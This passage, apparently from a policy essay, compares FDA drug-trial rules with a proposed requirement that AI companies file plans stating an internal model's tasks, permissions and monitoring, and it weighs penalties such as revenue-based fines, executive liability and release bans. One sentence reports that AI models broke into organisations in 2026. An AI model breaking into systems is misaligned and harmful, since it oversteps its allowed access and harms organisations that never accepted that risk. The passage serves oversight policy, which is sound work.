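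An AI company could similarly file a plan before it uses a model internally, stating the model's tasks, its permissions and how it will be monitored. However, a drug trial clearly starts when the first person receives a dose, while internal use may have no clear start. A trial also tests one substance, in fixed doses, for a written purpose, whereas staff may find a new use for a model every day, and the model itself may change every week. A 30-day wait for each new version would be unworkable, so the plan would have to cover a range of versions and uses, and the company would have to file again when it went outside that range.

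One argument for stricter rules on AI than on drug trials is that trial participants give informed consent, whereas the organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 had not agreed to any risk.

The biggest difference between drug regulation and a filing rule for internal AI models is what the company stands to lose. Drug companies cooperate with the FDA because they can't sell a drug without its approval, which requires trial results that the FDA accepts. A company that uses a model only for its own research needs no approval and still gets most of the benefit. A filing rule for internal models would therefore need a different penalty. Kwon and Casper list options that include fines based on revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what internal systems can do, and a ban on releasing models until the company shows that its internal ones comply. The ban comes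 closest to the FDA's power because it would make a company's income from public models depend on whether its internal ones comply, but it would not deter a company that had nothing on sale.
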